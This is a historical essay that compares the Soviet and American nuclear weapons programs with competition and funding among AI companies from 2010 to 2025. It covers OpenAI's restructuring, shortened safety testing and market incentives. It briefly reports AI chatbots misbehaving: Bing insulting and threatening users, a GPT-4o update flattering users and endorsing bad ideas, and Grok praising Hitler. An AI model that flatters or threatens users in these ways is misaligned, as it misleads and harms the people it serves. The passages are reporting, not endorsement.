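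Kurchatov could not tell most of his staff that some of his ideas came from intelligence. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he presented them in meetings and seminars as promising lines of research, and the physicists then worked them out independently. Colleagues admired his intuition, and some assumed that another secret Soviet group was working on the same problems. Repeating the work also helped check the intelligence, which Beria suspected might be a trap.

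Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American bomb because they were under pressure to finish quickly. Fear thus made the designers technically cautious, since a copy of a bomb that had already exploded was the least likely to fail. The Soviet program tested its first original design in 1951.

Historians and participants disagree about how much espionage contributed to the Soviet bomb. Goncharov and colleagues write that stolen designs allowed the Soviet Union to develop the bomb's parts and the laboratories that would work on them at the same time. Khariton and Smirnov, in *The Khariton version*, reject the claim that intelligence officers rather than physicists were responsible for the bomb. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Holloway suggested that the Soviet Union could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence.

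The timetable supports an estimate of that size. The 1946 resolution called for a plutonium bomb to be ready for testing by January 1, 1948, and the program was 20 months late. Its first full-scale reactor had problems, and the program produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Reed and Kramish calculate that the Soviet program took 32 months from its first chain reaction to its first bomb. The Americans, who had no design to copy, had taken 31 months.

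The first Soviet atomic bomb exploded at 7 a.m. on August 29, 1949, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, according to the Presidential Library's *The first Soviet atom bomb was tested*. Beria drove over to a Soviet physicist who had watched an American test in 1946 and asked whether the two explosions looked alike.

### Who bore the risk

Reed and Kramish report that program managers set deadlines to fall on Stalin's birthday or some other anniversary, whether or not it was safe to go ahead by then. This harmed the health of workers at Mayak. Liya Sokhina, a young chemist there, swept plutonium dust from the rafters without a mask or gloves. She said that workers typically received 100 rad of radiation a year, about 20 times the present American limit, and that many of her colleagues died in the 1950s. The same haste damaged the environment, Holloway notes in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*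 (2004), his review of a Russian account.

The 1946 resolution on KB-11 listed ten laboratories to set up there, with the one for preventing accidents last. The designers checked the bomb thoroughly before testing it because they could expect punishment if it failed. They were careless about chemists' health because they probably would not be punished if a chemist developed lung disease.

Secrecy protected these choices from criticism. A tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak in 1957, and the Soviet government did not admit it until 1989. The American program also put people at risk without telling them. In December 1949 the operators of Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine in an experiment connected with detecting Soviet plutonium plants, and people living nearby did not find out until 1986. By then they could sue, though, and the documents became public before the Cold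 War ended.

### The Atomic Energy Act

The American program was also a state monopoly, though no figure like Beria ran it. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946, and on January 1, 1947, the Army handed the program to a new Atomic Energy Commission, run by five civilians. The commission owned all fissile material in the country, the uranium-235 and plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The act also made all information about making or using atomic weapons secret, as "restricted data," unless the commission released it, so a physicist's new idea about bombs was secret from the moment he had it. Passing such data to a foreign country with intent to harm the United States could carry the death penalty. Inventors could not patent anything useful only for weapons.

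No company could therefore own or sell a bomb. The commission still kept the wartime practice of hiring contractors to run its laboratories and plants. The University of California, which had wanted to stop running Los Alamos, managed it until 2006. General Electric took over Hanford from DuPont, and the government built the company a nuclear research laboratory near its headquarters in Schenectady, New York.

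In 1949 Truman asked the telephone company AT&T to run Sandia, the laboratory that engineered the non-nuclear parts of the weapons. AT&T ran it through its manufacturing company, Western Electric, and took no profit or fee. The Justice Department had just sued to make AT&T give up Western Electric. The Defense Department later supported AT&T, citing its military work, and AT&T kept Western Electric under a 1956 settlement. Sandia was only part of that work, and AT&T might have kept Western Electric anyway, but running a weapons laboratory could win a contractor influential support within the government even if it earned no profit.

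### Two laboratories on each side

Edward Teller left Los Alamos convinced that it was working too slowly on the hydrogen bomb, and he pushed for a second weapons laboratory. The Atomic Energy Commission opposed the idea, but Teller found allies in Ernest Lawrence and the Air Force, which considered paying for a laboratory itself. The commission gave in, and in September 1952 the University of California opened a laboratory at Livermore, on a former naval air station. Two months later Los Alamos exploded the first full-scale hydrogen device. Teller's original argument for a second laboratory no longer applied, but Livermore stayed open.

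Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed badly, and one left part of its steel tower standing. The laboratory needed a success that Los Alamos had not already had, so it took more technical risks. In 1956 the Navy wanted a warhead light enough for a submarine-launched missile. Teller promised more than the Los Alamos representative would, and Livermore got the job of designing the warhead for the Polaris missile.

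The Soviet government copied this arrangement too. In 1955 it founded a second laboratory, in the Urals, later known as Chelyabinsk-70, and moved some of Khariton's staff there. By the autumn of 1962 the two laboratories had designed almost identical hydrogen warheads, and officials planned to choose between them after testing both, according to sakharov.space. Sakharov thought the duplicate test was a crime, because its fallout would kill people and it would teach the designers nothing. He appealed to the responsible minister and then, by telephone, to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, but the test went ahead. Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that he put his head on the table and wept.

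The two Soviet laboratories raced each other even though one government owned both. Their managers competed for orders, prestige and the next year's budget, all of which came from the same ministry. The laboratories had no shareholders and could not sell anything, but in the terms of the race model, these rewards gave each an immediate income from coming first.

Rivalry between the American laboratories had advantages. Each had experts who could find mistakes in the other's designs, and the government still uses them this way. A government with only one laboratory has to trust it on most technical questions. But the second laboratory also added another group of experts with an interest in making more weapons.

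### The missile gap

The armed services and their suppliers had similar interests. By the late 1950s the Air Force was paying Convair to build the Atlas intercontinental missile, Martin to build the Titan and Boeing to develop the Minuteman. Lockheed was building Polaris for the Navy. The Army had developed a medium-range missile, Jupiter, that did nearly the same job as the Air Force's Thor. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the Defense Department stopped trying to choose between the two and ordered both.

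The rocket that launched Sputnik could also carry a warhead to the United States. American intelligence reported in August 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. The difference between that force and the planned American one became known as the missile gap. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

Estimates of the Soviet missile force varied with the interests of the people who made them. In 1960 Air Force intelligence forecast the largest force, while Army and Navy intelligence forecast a much smaller one. The Air Force was responsible for land-based intercontinental missiles and would receive most of the money for catching up. Its analysts may still have been honest, since they had few photographs of the Soviet Union and missing a real buildup could have been disastrous.

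Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He also misled his own colleagues, according to a note by the historian Vladislav Zubok printed alongside Goncharov and colleagues' article. In a December 1959 memorandum, Khrushchev assured the party leadership that the country could already mass-produce rockets for any military purpose, but production of intercontinental missiles had not begun. There were four unwieldy R-7s at a launch site near Plesetsk, in northern Russia. Khrushchev wanted to cut the army by a third and spend the savings on the economy, and his claim made the cut look safe.

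American satellites began to return photographs in August 1960. By September 1961 the official estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, remembered the count as four missiles, against about 40 American ones. On either figure, the United States was ahead.

The correction came too late to stop the buildup. Kennedy's administration already knew the truth when it settled on a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Air Force had asked for more, and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, thought Congress would not accept fewer. By then the program had contractors, bases and supporters in Congress, none of which depended on how many missiles the Soviet Union had.

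Soviet missile designers also competed. Sergei Korolev, who had built the R-7, had rivals in Mikhail Yangel and Vladimir Chelomei, and Chelomei hired Khrushchev's son. In October 1960 Yangel's team was trying to launch its first R-16 before the anniversary of the revolution. When the fueled rocket developed faults, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the missile forces, ordered repairs on the pad. An engine fired, and the explosion killed Nedelin and more than 70 others. The government announced that Nedelin had died in an airplane crash.

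### Governments stop the tests

Laboratories on both sides needed nuclear tests to develop new weapons, and their governments controlled the test sites, the fissile material and the money. A head of government could therefore order the tests stopped if he was willing to overrule the people who understood the weapons best.

Public alarm about fallout made President Dwight Eisenhower interested in a test ban. In June 1957 Lawrence, Teller and another Livermore physicist went to the White House to argue against one. They told him they could develop "clean" bombs, which would produce almost no fallout, with six or seven more years of testing. Eisenhower hesitated, but after Sputnik he set up a committee of science advisers who did not work for the weapons laboratories, and they told him a ban would benefit the country. In August 1958 he offered to suspend tests while the two sides negotiated.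 Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States all stopped testing that autumn.

The laboratories observed the moratorium but kept looking for reasons to resume testing. Teller and others argued that the Soviet Union could hide an underground test by setting it off in a huge cavern to muffle the shock. The physics was sound, and the possibility of hidden tests made a treaty covering underground tests much harder to negotiate. The laboratories also cited weapons safety. When the moratorium began, designers were unsure whether some warheads might produce a small nuclear explosion if a fire or a dropped crate set off their explosives. Eisenhower secretly allowed Los Alamos to study the problem in experiments with almost no nuclear yield.

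Livermore tried to make the Polaris warhead safe by putting inside the core a neutron-absorbing wire that a motor would pull out when the weapon was armed. The wire tended to stick, and by the mid-1960s engineers suspected that most warheads of one version would not explode. A full test might have led to a better design sooner, so the laboratories' need for testing was at least partly real. But Livermore had promised this warhead before it knew how to make it safe.

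The moratorium lasted nearly three years. On July 10, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Khrushchev told his senior weapons scientists that testing would resume on September 1, as Reed and Kramish recount. Sakharov passed him a note arguing that new tests would mainly help the Americans. Over dinner, Khrushchev told him in front of the others that scientists should make bombs and leave politics to politicians. Sakharov went back to Arzamas-16 and assigned people to design a 100-megaton bomb, which Khrushchev wanted for its political effect.

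They worked on the design while others were already building the device. Their calculations showed that the full explosion would cause serious fallout over the Soviet Union, so they replaced some components with inert material. The test on October 30, less than four months after the meeting, yielded about 50 megatons, the largest explosion people have produced.

The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing. In March 1962 Kennedy ruled out another moratorium without inspections. He argued that top scientists in a free society would not keep preparing for an experiment that might never take place. A pause was less risky for a laboratory in a closed town, because its staff had few other places to go. During a long pause without inspections, the United States could therefore lose the scientists it would need if the Soviet Union cheated.

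The two governments still could not agree on inspections for a complete ban, so in 1963 they agreed on a partial one. It prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but allowed underground tests. Sakharov had urged his superiors to accept this compromise, and he believed that the treaty saved hundreds of thousands of lives, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. He stayed at the weapons laboratory partly because he thought his presence might matter in another crisis. The authorities removed him from secret work in 1968, after his essay on peace and intellectual freedom appeared abroad.

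Teller and John Foster, the director of Livermore, testified in the US Senate against the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, supported it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support conditional on a vigorous underground test program and well-funded laboratories. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Fallout decreased, but weapons development hardly slowed, and about two-thirds of all American nuclear tests took place after the treaty.

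The laboratories were more successful in 1978, when President Jimmy Carter was negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore met him and warned that the weapons would become unreliable without tests. Harold Agnew, the Los Alamos director, later claimed that they had changed Carter's mind. He may have exaggerated, since Carter also faced opposition from the military and the Senate. The United States stopped testing only in 1992, after Congress voted for a moratorium. The laboratories then received a large program to maintain the weapons through computer simulation and other experiments.

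### When the wages stopped

The Soviet Union conducted its last nuclear test in October 1990 and dissolved in December 1991. Russia inherited Arzamas-16, which regained its old name, Sarov. Khariton remained the laboratory's scientific director until 1992. The new government could not pay for the weapons complex, and inflation destroyed the value of the wages it did pay.

For four decades the state had kept its weapons scientists by paying them well, isolating them and watching them. In the 1990s their pay was low and often months late. In October 1996 Vladimir Nechai, the director of Chelyabinsk-70, shot himself after months of being unable to pay his staff. Workers at Sarov went on strike over wages in 1998. Valentin Tikhonov, who surveyed employees in the nuclear cities for the Carnegie Endowment in 1999, found that more than 60% earned less than $50 a month.

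Western governments feared that Soviet weapons scientists would sell their knowledge to countries that wanted a bomb. In February 1992 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore visited Sarov, and scientists from the two laboratories were soon doing joint experiments with the designers they had competed against throughout their careers. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center, which began work in Moscow in 1994. It paid weapons scientists directly for civilian research so that their institutes could not keep the money. A separate American program, the Nuclear Cities Initiative, tried from 1998 to create civilian jobs in Sarov and two other closed cities.

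The US General Accounting Office found in 1999 that only 37% of the money in another such program had gone to scientists and institutes in the former Soviet Union, while about half had gone to American weapons laboratories. Many of the scientists who received grants worked on them part-time and continued to design weapons. The programs were therefore better at giving scientists a reason to stay than at moving them into civilian work.

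It is harder to establish whether the payments prevented anyone from leaving. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists for a 2005 article, and about a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists with Western grants were less willing. However, grants did not go to people at random, so they may not explain the difference, and people who would consider such a job might not take it. In 1992, Russian security officers at a Moscow airport did stop a group of missile specialists on their way to North Korea.

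Very few nuclear weapons designers are known to have worked for such countries. Grants probably helped, and several of the state's older controls had survived the collapse. Sarov was still a closed city, and people with recent access to secrets needed permission to travel abroad. The designers' homes and families were inside the fence, many believed in the work, and no other employer in Russia could legally use their knowledge of bombs. Designers who wanted to earn more in Russia usually had to leave the field, and many younger employees did so to go into business.

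Government funding recovered after 2000, and the laboratory continued to work on nuclear weapons. *The politics of nuclear cultural heritage in a closed city* (Rindzevičiūtė, 2025) describes how Sarov, which remains closed, has opened a museum to present itself as a place of national heritage.

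## AI research moves into investor-funded companies, 2010–2025

Unlike a Russian weapons designer in the 1990s, an AI researcher in the 2010s could earn more without leaving the field. Several companies were hiring, and most paid far more than a university. Governments had funded much of the academic research behind modern AI, but they did not try to own the field as the Atomic Energy Commission had owned American fissile material. The people who first set out to build AGI therefore looked for private money.

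### DeepMind finds a buyer

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with money from technology investors. Google bought it in January 2014, after Facebook had also tried. Press reports put the price between $400 million and $650 million. According to Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It*, the sale reportedly depended on Google's creating an ethics board. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, told The Guardian that he could not think of another small group that had set up such a check on the large company buying it. Google never announced who was on the board. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's leaders had asked for a more independent legal structure for years without getting one.

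Google's ownership gave DeepMind funding similar to a government budget. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million, and its parent company forgave £1.1 billion of its debt. DeepMind did not need customers of its own, so its researchers could spend years on programs that played Go or predicted the shapes of proteins.

### OpenAI without investors

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would give the technology to the world through a nonprofit. The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which compiles messages made public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. In November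 2015 Altman planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Its backers committed $1 billion, a figure Musk had insisted on because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. The nonprofit eventually raised $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, and more than $100 million in cloud credits and discounts (OpenAI, 2024).

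OpenAI was competing for staff before it had produced anything. On the day of the announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had agreed to join. The next day, OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000 and asked them to promise to ignore other offers. Groves had worried about universities that would not release their physicists, but he never had to outbid the German program for staff.

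At first OpenAI's leaders thought talent mattered more than equipment. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, told Musk that AI lacked key ideas, which came from top people, and that large computer clusters mattered less. By July 2017 he was putting more emphasis on hardware. Researchers had learned to run one large experiment across hundreds of chips, and he wanted OpenAI to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought AGI might need less than $10 billion of hardware in total. That month Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote that he and Sutskever expected OpenAI to be a nonprofit through 2017, a for-profit company from 2018 and finally a "Government project (when: ??)".

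### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, while it was still only a nonprofit. In it, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and expressed concern that the last stage of development could become a race without time for precautions. OpenAI said it would stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

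In the race model, this amounts to a promise of almost zero enmity toward a careful rival. A participant that kept the promise would have no reason to cut its precautions to overtake. But the promise was weak in practice, because OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival shared its values and had to help only if it was behind. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, on the grounds that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

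By the end of 2025 OpenAI had not announced that any rival met the conditions. Anthropic was the obvious candidate, since former OpenAI staff had founded it to be more careful, but the two companies were close competitors and neither publicly conceded that the other would reach AGI first. OpenAI's April 2026 statement of principles does not mention stepping aside to help a competitor, according to Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. OpenAI now expects to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

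### Capped profits and Microsoft's money

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders estimated that AGI would cost about $10 billion, more than 70 times what they had raised in cash donations. In March they created what OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company, which could take investment but remained under the nonprofit's control. The earliest investors could receive at most 100 times their money, and the nonprofit would own everything above that. Only board members without a financial stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also repeated that it would merge with a like-minded organization to avoid a race, even if its investors then got nothing.

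OpenAI's new company hoped to create safe AGI first and then work out how to earn a return. It did not intend to sell products. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) explained that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs but "would mean changing our focus", so it would license some technology to Microsoft instead. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could refuse to license anything if doing so went against its mission.

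That plan lasted about a year. OpenAI later acknowledged that by 2020 it could not raise more capital without showing that its technology could earn money before AGI arrived. It therefore built its first product, paid access to its language model GPT-3. This change did not require anyone at OpenAI to become greedier, because the company needed more computing power than one investor's first payment would buy, and the next investors wanted evidence of sales.

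Anthropic went through the same change in about two years. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice president of research, and his sister Daniela started it in 2021 with at least nine other people from OpenAI, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who had long worried about AI risk, led its first funding round, which raised $124 million. In Anthropic (2021), Dario Amodei said he expected to concentrate on research in the near term.

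Anthropic had about 40 staff in 2022, when it raised $580 million in a second round led by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. By its third round, which raised $450 million in May 2023, the company was selling its Claude models and wanted to use part of the money to expand its range of products, according to Orrick's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Research* (2023). The venture firm Spark Capital led the round, and one of its partners joined Anthropic's board. Google also invested.

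### How revenue pays for the next model

By 2023 both companies depended on the same funding cycle:

1. A company raises capital by selling shares, often to a cloud provider or a chip maker.
2. It spends much of the money on computing power. Belfield calculates that OpenAI used 10,000 times as much computation to train GPT-4 as it had for GPT-2, about four years earlier. He puts the cost of another increase of that size by 2030 at hundreds of billions of dollars.
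3. It trains a new model. Models have improved fairly predictably with more computation and data, so investors can expect a return on this spending without waiting for a new idea.
4. It sells the model, through subscriptions to individuals and usage fees to businesses.
5. Rising sales persuade investors that the next model will earn more still. They pay a higher price per share, and the company can raise more money without giving up as much ownership.

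Companies usually report these sales as a run rate, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. When sales are growing, the run rate is higher than the year's actual revenue. The figures below come from the companies and are rounded.

| Revenue run rate | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $2 billion | $6 billion | More than $20 billion |
| Anthropic | $0.1 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |

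OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, pointed out in January 2026 that the company's computing capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, almost exactly as fast as its revenue. She took this as a sign that more computing power brings in more revenue. The same figures would appear if OpenAI had bought as much computing power as its sales and investors could pay for. Both are probably true, with computing power bringing in revenue that helps pay for more computing power.

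Sales did not cover the cost of developing AI. The Information reported that OpenAI took in about $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025 and spent $6.7 billion on research and development alone. Revenue mattered mostly because it helped persuade new investors. Suppliers also became investors. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. A company with such commitments has to keep growing. If a delayed model slows its sales, it will have to raise money on worse terms while still paying for computing power.

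### A weapons budget works differently

The Manhattan Project spent almost all of its money before it had a bomb, and an unfinished bomb earned no revenue. Officials kept funding weapons because they feared a rival, so a mistaken estimate of the rival's strength, such as the missile gap, could increase the budget.

An AI company gets more reliable feedback on its current product than a state weapons program does, because customers stop paying for a bad one. But current sales are weak evidence of whether AGI is near or whether a rival will reach it first. Investors who fund a model two generations away are relying on a forecast, much as Congress did when it funded weapons programs.

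The difference in funding matters most when a participant wants to pause. During the nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961, governments kept funding their weapons laboratories, whose staff complained but kept their jobs. An AI company that released nothing for three years would probably lose most of its customers to competitors, and then its investors. DeepMind, funded by Google's advertising income, could have survived such a pause more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic.

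### OpenAI's restructuring

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said it capped profits so that it would not have an incentive to capture unlimited value and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. At first it set a lower cap for later investors. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post on an online forum, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits", apparently for new investors. But press reports in 2023 said that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling in about four years.

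Investors wanted OpenAI to remove the cap on their returns. ITPro's *OpenAI is shifting to a for-profit corporate structure* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI promised to do so within two years when it raised $6.6 billion in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI said that investors putting in such large sums needed ordinary shares and "less structural bespokeness". Under its plan at the time, a public benefit corporation would have run the business, and the nonprofit would have turned to charitable work in health, education and science. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, led a $40 billion round in 2025 and could have cut it to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

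California and Delaware had legal authority over the nonprofit's assets, and their attorneys general negotiated with OpenAI for nearly a year. Under the final arrangement in October 2025, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received shares worth about $130 billion, according to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft got a 27% stake, worth about $135 billion, and access to OpenAI's technology, including any AGI, until 2032. Delaware's attorney general also obtained two conditions that bear directly on the race. Directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety questions, and a committee of the Foundation's board can halt a release.

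Musk had sued to undo the change, but a judge dismissed his claims in May 2026 because he had filed them too late, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. The ruling therefore did not settle whether the founders had broken a promise to donors.

The restructuring gave OpenAI more formal power to stop but less financial reason to do so. Under the old cap, the nonprofit would have owned nearly all the value of an extremely successful AGI. Shareholders now divide that value in proportion to their holdings, without a limit. If OpenAI's argument for the cap was right, lifting it restored the incentive it was designed to remove. The new safety conditions may outweigh this, but only if the directors, most of whom sit on both boards, are willing to use them against a company that needs to keep raising money.

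### ChatGPT and shorter safety tests

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free research preview. Two months later it had an estimated 100 million users. Google had a similar system, LaMDA, but had not opened it to the public. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, told employees that the company had to be more conservative than a small start-up because its reputation was at stake. Google's managers then declared a "code red". The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google planned to show more than 20 new products that year and had created a "green lane" to speed up reviews of whether its products were fair and ethical.

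Microsoft put a version of OpenAI's next model into its search engine, Bing, in February. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that the company had made Google dance. Within days the Bing chatbot was insulting and threatening some users, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up the race. It released Claude in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4. Anthropic explained that the gap between Claude and what was already public had narrowed, so a release would do less to push others forward. The delay shows that a young company could give up first place when it had little revenue to lose. The delay did not slow the race, because OpenAI released a chatbot anyway.

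The best-documented change since then has been in how long models are tested before release. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 and making it safer before releasing it. The Washington Post reported that employees had to fit the tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week before its May 2024 release, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI presented GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine OpenAI's newest models.

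OpenAI said it had not cut corners on GPT-4o, although a spokeswoman conceded that the launch had been stressful for staff. In 2025 it said that automation had made its tests faster. That is plausible for some tests, and a shorter test can be as good as a longer one. But testers quoted by the Financial Times had found dangerous abilities in GPT-4 only after two months of work, and a week would not have been enough to find them. Much of this reporting relies on unnamed employees, and it is stronger evidence that commercial deadlines shortened testing than that the models became more dangerous as a result.

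OpenAI stated the incentive more clearly in April 2025, when it revised its rules for dangerous capabilities so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision and keep its protections stronger than the competitor's.

### Whether customers reward safety

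Some people in the industry argue that the market rewards safety. A bank or a hospital doesn't want a model that makes things up, leaks data or follows instructions hidden in an email, so a safer company should win more business. The best evidence for this is the growth of Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from businesses and has made safety part of its brand. In mid-2025 the venture firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic had 32% of business spending on language models, ahead of OpenAI's 25%. However, Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and its survey found that customers cared most about performance. Many chose Claude because it was good at writing software, so it is hard to tell from sales figures whether customers are paying for safety or for programming ability.

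Consumers have reacted inconsistently to flattery from AI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in a way that made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. Some expert testers had said beforehand that its behavior felt slightly off, but users in the trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI released the update. Public complaints led the company to withdraw it within days. GPT-4o still flattered users after that, though less, and when OpenAI replaced it with a less flattering model in August, so many users protested that the company brought it back for subscribers.

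Governments can also award contracts to a company soon after a public failure. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, generated public posts praising Hitler. Less than a week later the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Liability has had more visible effects. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They claimed the company had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests to beat Google. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death, but it announced parental controls within a week of the lawsuit and introduced them the next month. By February 2026 several safety-related lawsuits named both OpenAI and Altman (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*).

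Lawsuits work best when a harm has already happened, a court can trace it to one product, and the company can afford to pay. None of these conditions is likely to hold for the disasters in the race model. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025. If one of its systems did $10 trillion of damage, the company's entire value would cover at most 5% of it, and its shareholders could lose no more than their shares. The government had protected DuPont by contract against the cost of a nuclear accident. Limited liability gives AI investors similar protection against the largest accidents without a negotiated contract.

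Customers and courts therefore reward some kinds of safety, mainly those that show up in daily use. They are much less likely to reward an extra month spent looking for a rare and catastrophic failure, because a company that skips the search usually looks just as safe.

### Racing for safety's sake

OpenAI was in a hurry before it had anything to sell, so profit cannot explain its urgency. Like Szilard in 1939, Musk and Sutskever wanted to be first because they distrusted whoever else might be. In February 2016, Musk wrote to Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news. Tom's Hardware reported that Musk feared Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". In 2017, Sutskever wanted an "overwhelming hardware advantage" so that OpenAI could set the conditions under which AGI was created.

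In principle, a founder who cares only about a safe outcome would make different decisions from an investor who wants profit. The founder would feel little hostility toward an equally careful rival, while the investor might feel a great deal. If the company were well ahead, the founder would use the lead to work on safety, but the investor would usually prefer to use it to increase sales.

In practice, companies' safety missions and their commercial needs have mostly led to the same decisions. Anthropic's founders argued that they could not do useful safety research, or influence the rest of the industry, without models as capable as their competitors'. Those models cost billions of dollars, so the company needed revenue and regular releases. A company that believes it is more careful than the others can sincerely use this argument to justify almost any release. OpenAI's nonprofit board could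 not easily put the mission ahead of the wishes of employees and investors, who got Altman reinstated within five days after the board dismissed him in 2023.

Distrust has also increased the number of participants. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders wanted an alternative to OpenAI. The entrepreneur Sebastien Laye wrote in a Washington Examiner opinion article, *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), that nearly all the leading research teams trace their origins to DeepMind and OpenAI, which is an exaggeration, especially for China. In March 2023, Musk incorporated xAI and, later that month, signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

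## AI employees who can leave, 2023–2026

The researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic could compete with their former employer immediately, partly because of an 1872 California law that voids any contract stopping a person from practicing a lawful profession, trade or business. In many other states, employers can ask recruits to sign a non-compete agreement, a promise not to work for a competitor for some time after they leave. California courts will not enforce even a narrow one against an employee. The exceptions mostly cover people who sell or dissolve a business, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Contracts in restraint of trade* (2023).

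California's attorney general estimated in 2023 that about 45% of businesses in the state still put such clauses in their contracts, and some employees presumably obeyed them. Since 2024 it has been unlawful even to include one. California's Business and Professions Code section 16600.5 makes these agreements unenforceable even if the employee signed them in another state or country. British courts do not have to follow it, though, and Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had kept some British staff from joining competitors for up to a year, on full pay.

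Trade-secret law still applies in California, so an engineer can take skills and experience to a competitor but not source code, model weights or confidential training methods. In August 2025, xAI sued a former researcher, Xuechen Li, claiming that he had stolen secrets about Grok to take to OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI too, citing eight employees who had moved there at around the same time. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI twice. In June 2026 she ruled that asking a recruit about past work is a routine part of hiring and does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The litigator Sarah Tishler, whose comments Beck Reed Riden reproduces, explained that downloaded files were not enough on their own and that xAI had to show OpenAI had received and used the secrets. A company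 can therefore sue an employee who copies its files, but it can do little about a competitor that hires people who remember how its models work.

Companies cannot keep staff by contract, so they use shares that vest, or become the employee's property, only after a set time. Anyone who leaves earlier loses them. Shares also give employees a financial stake in who wins, which raises their enmity in the race model.

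### The board dismisses Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal authority over the company when it voted on November 16, 2023, to dismiss Sam Altman. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) recounts that the board announced the decision the next day and claimed that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, executives told the directors that the whole executive team would quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes.

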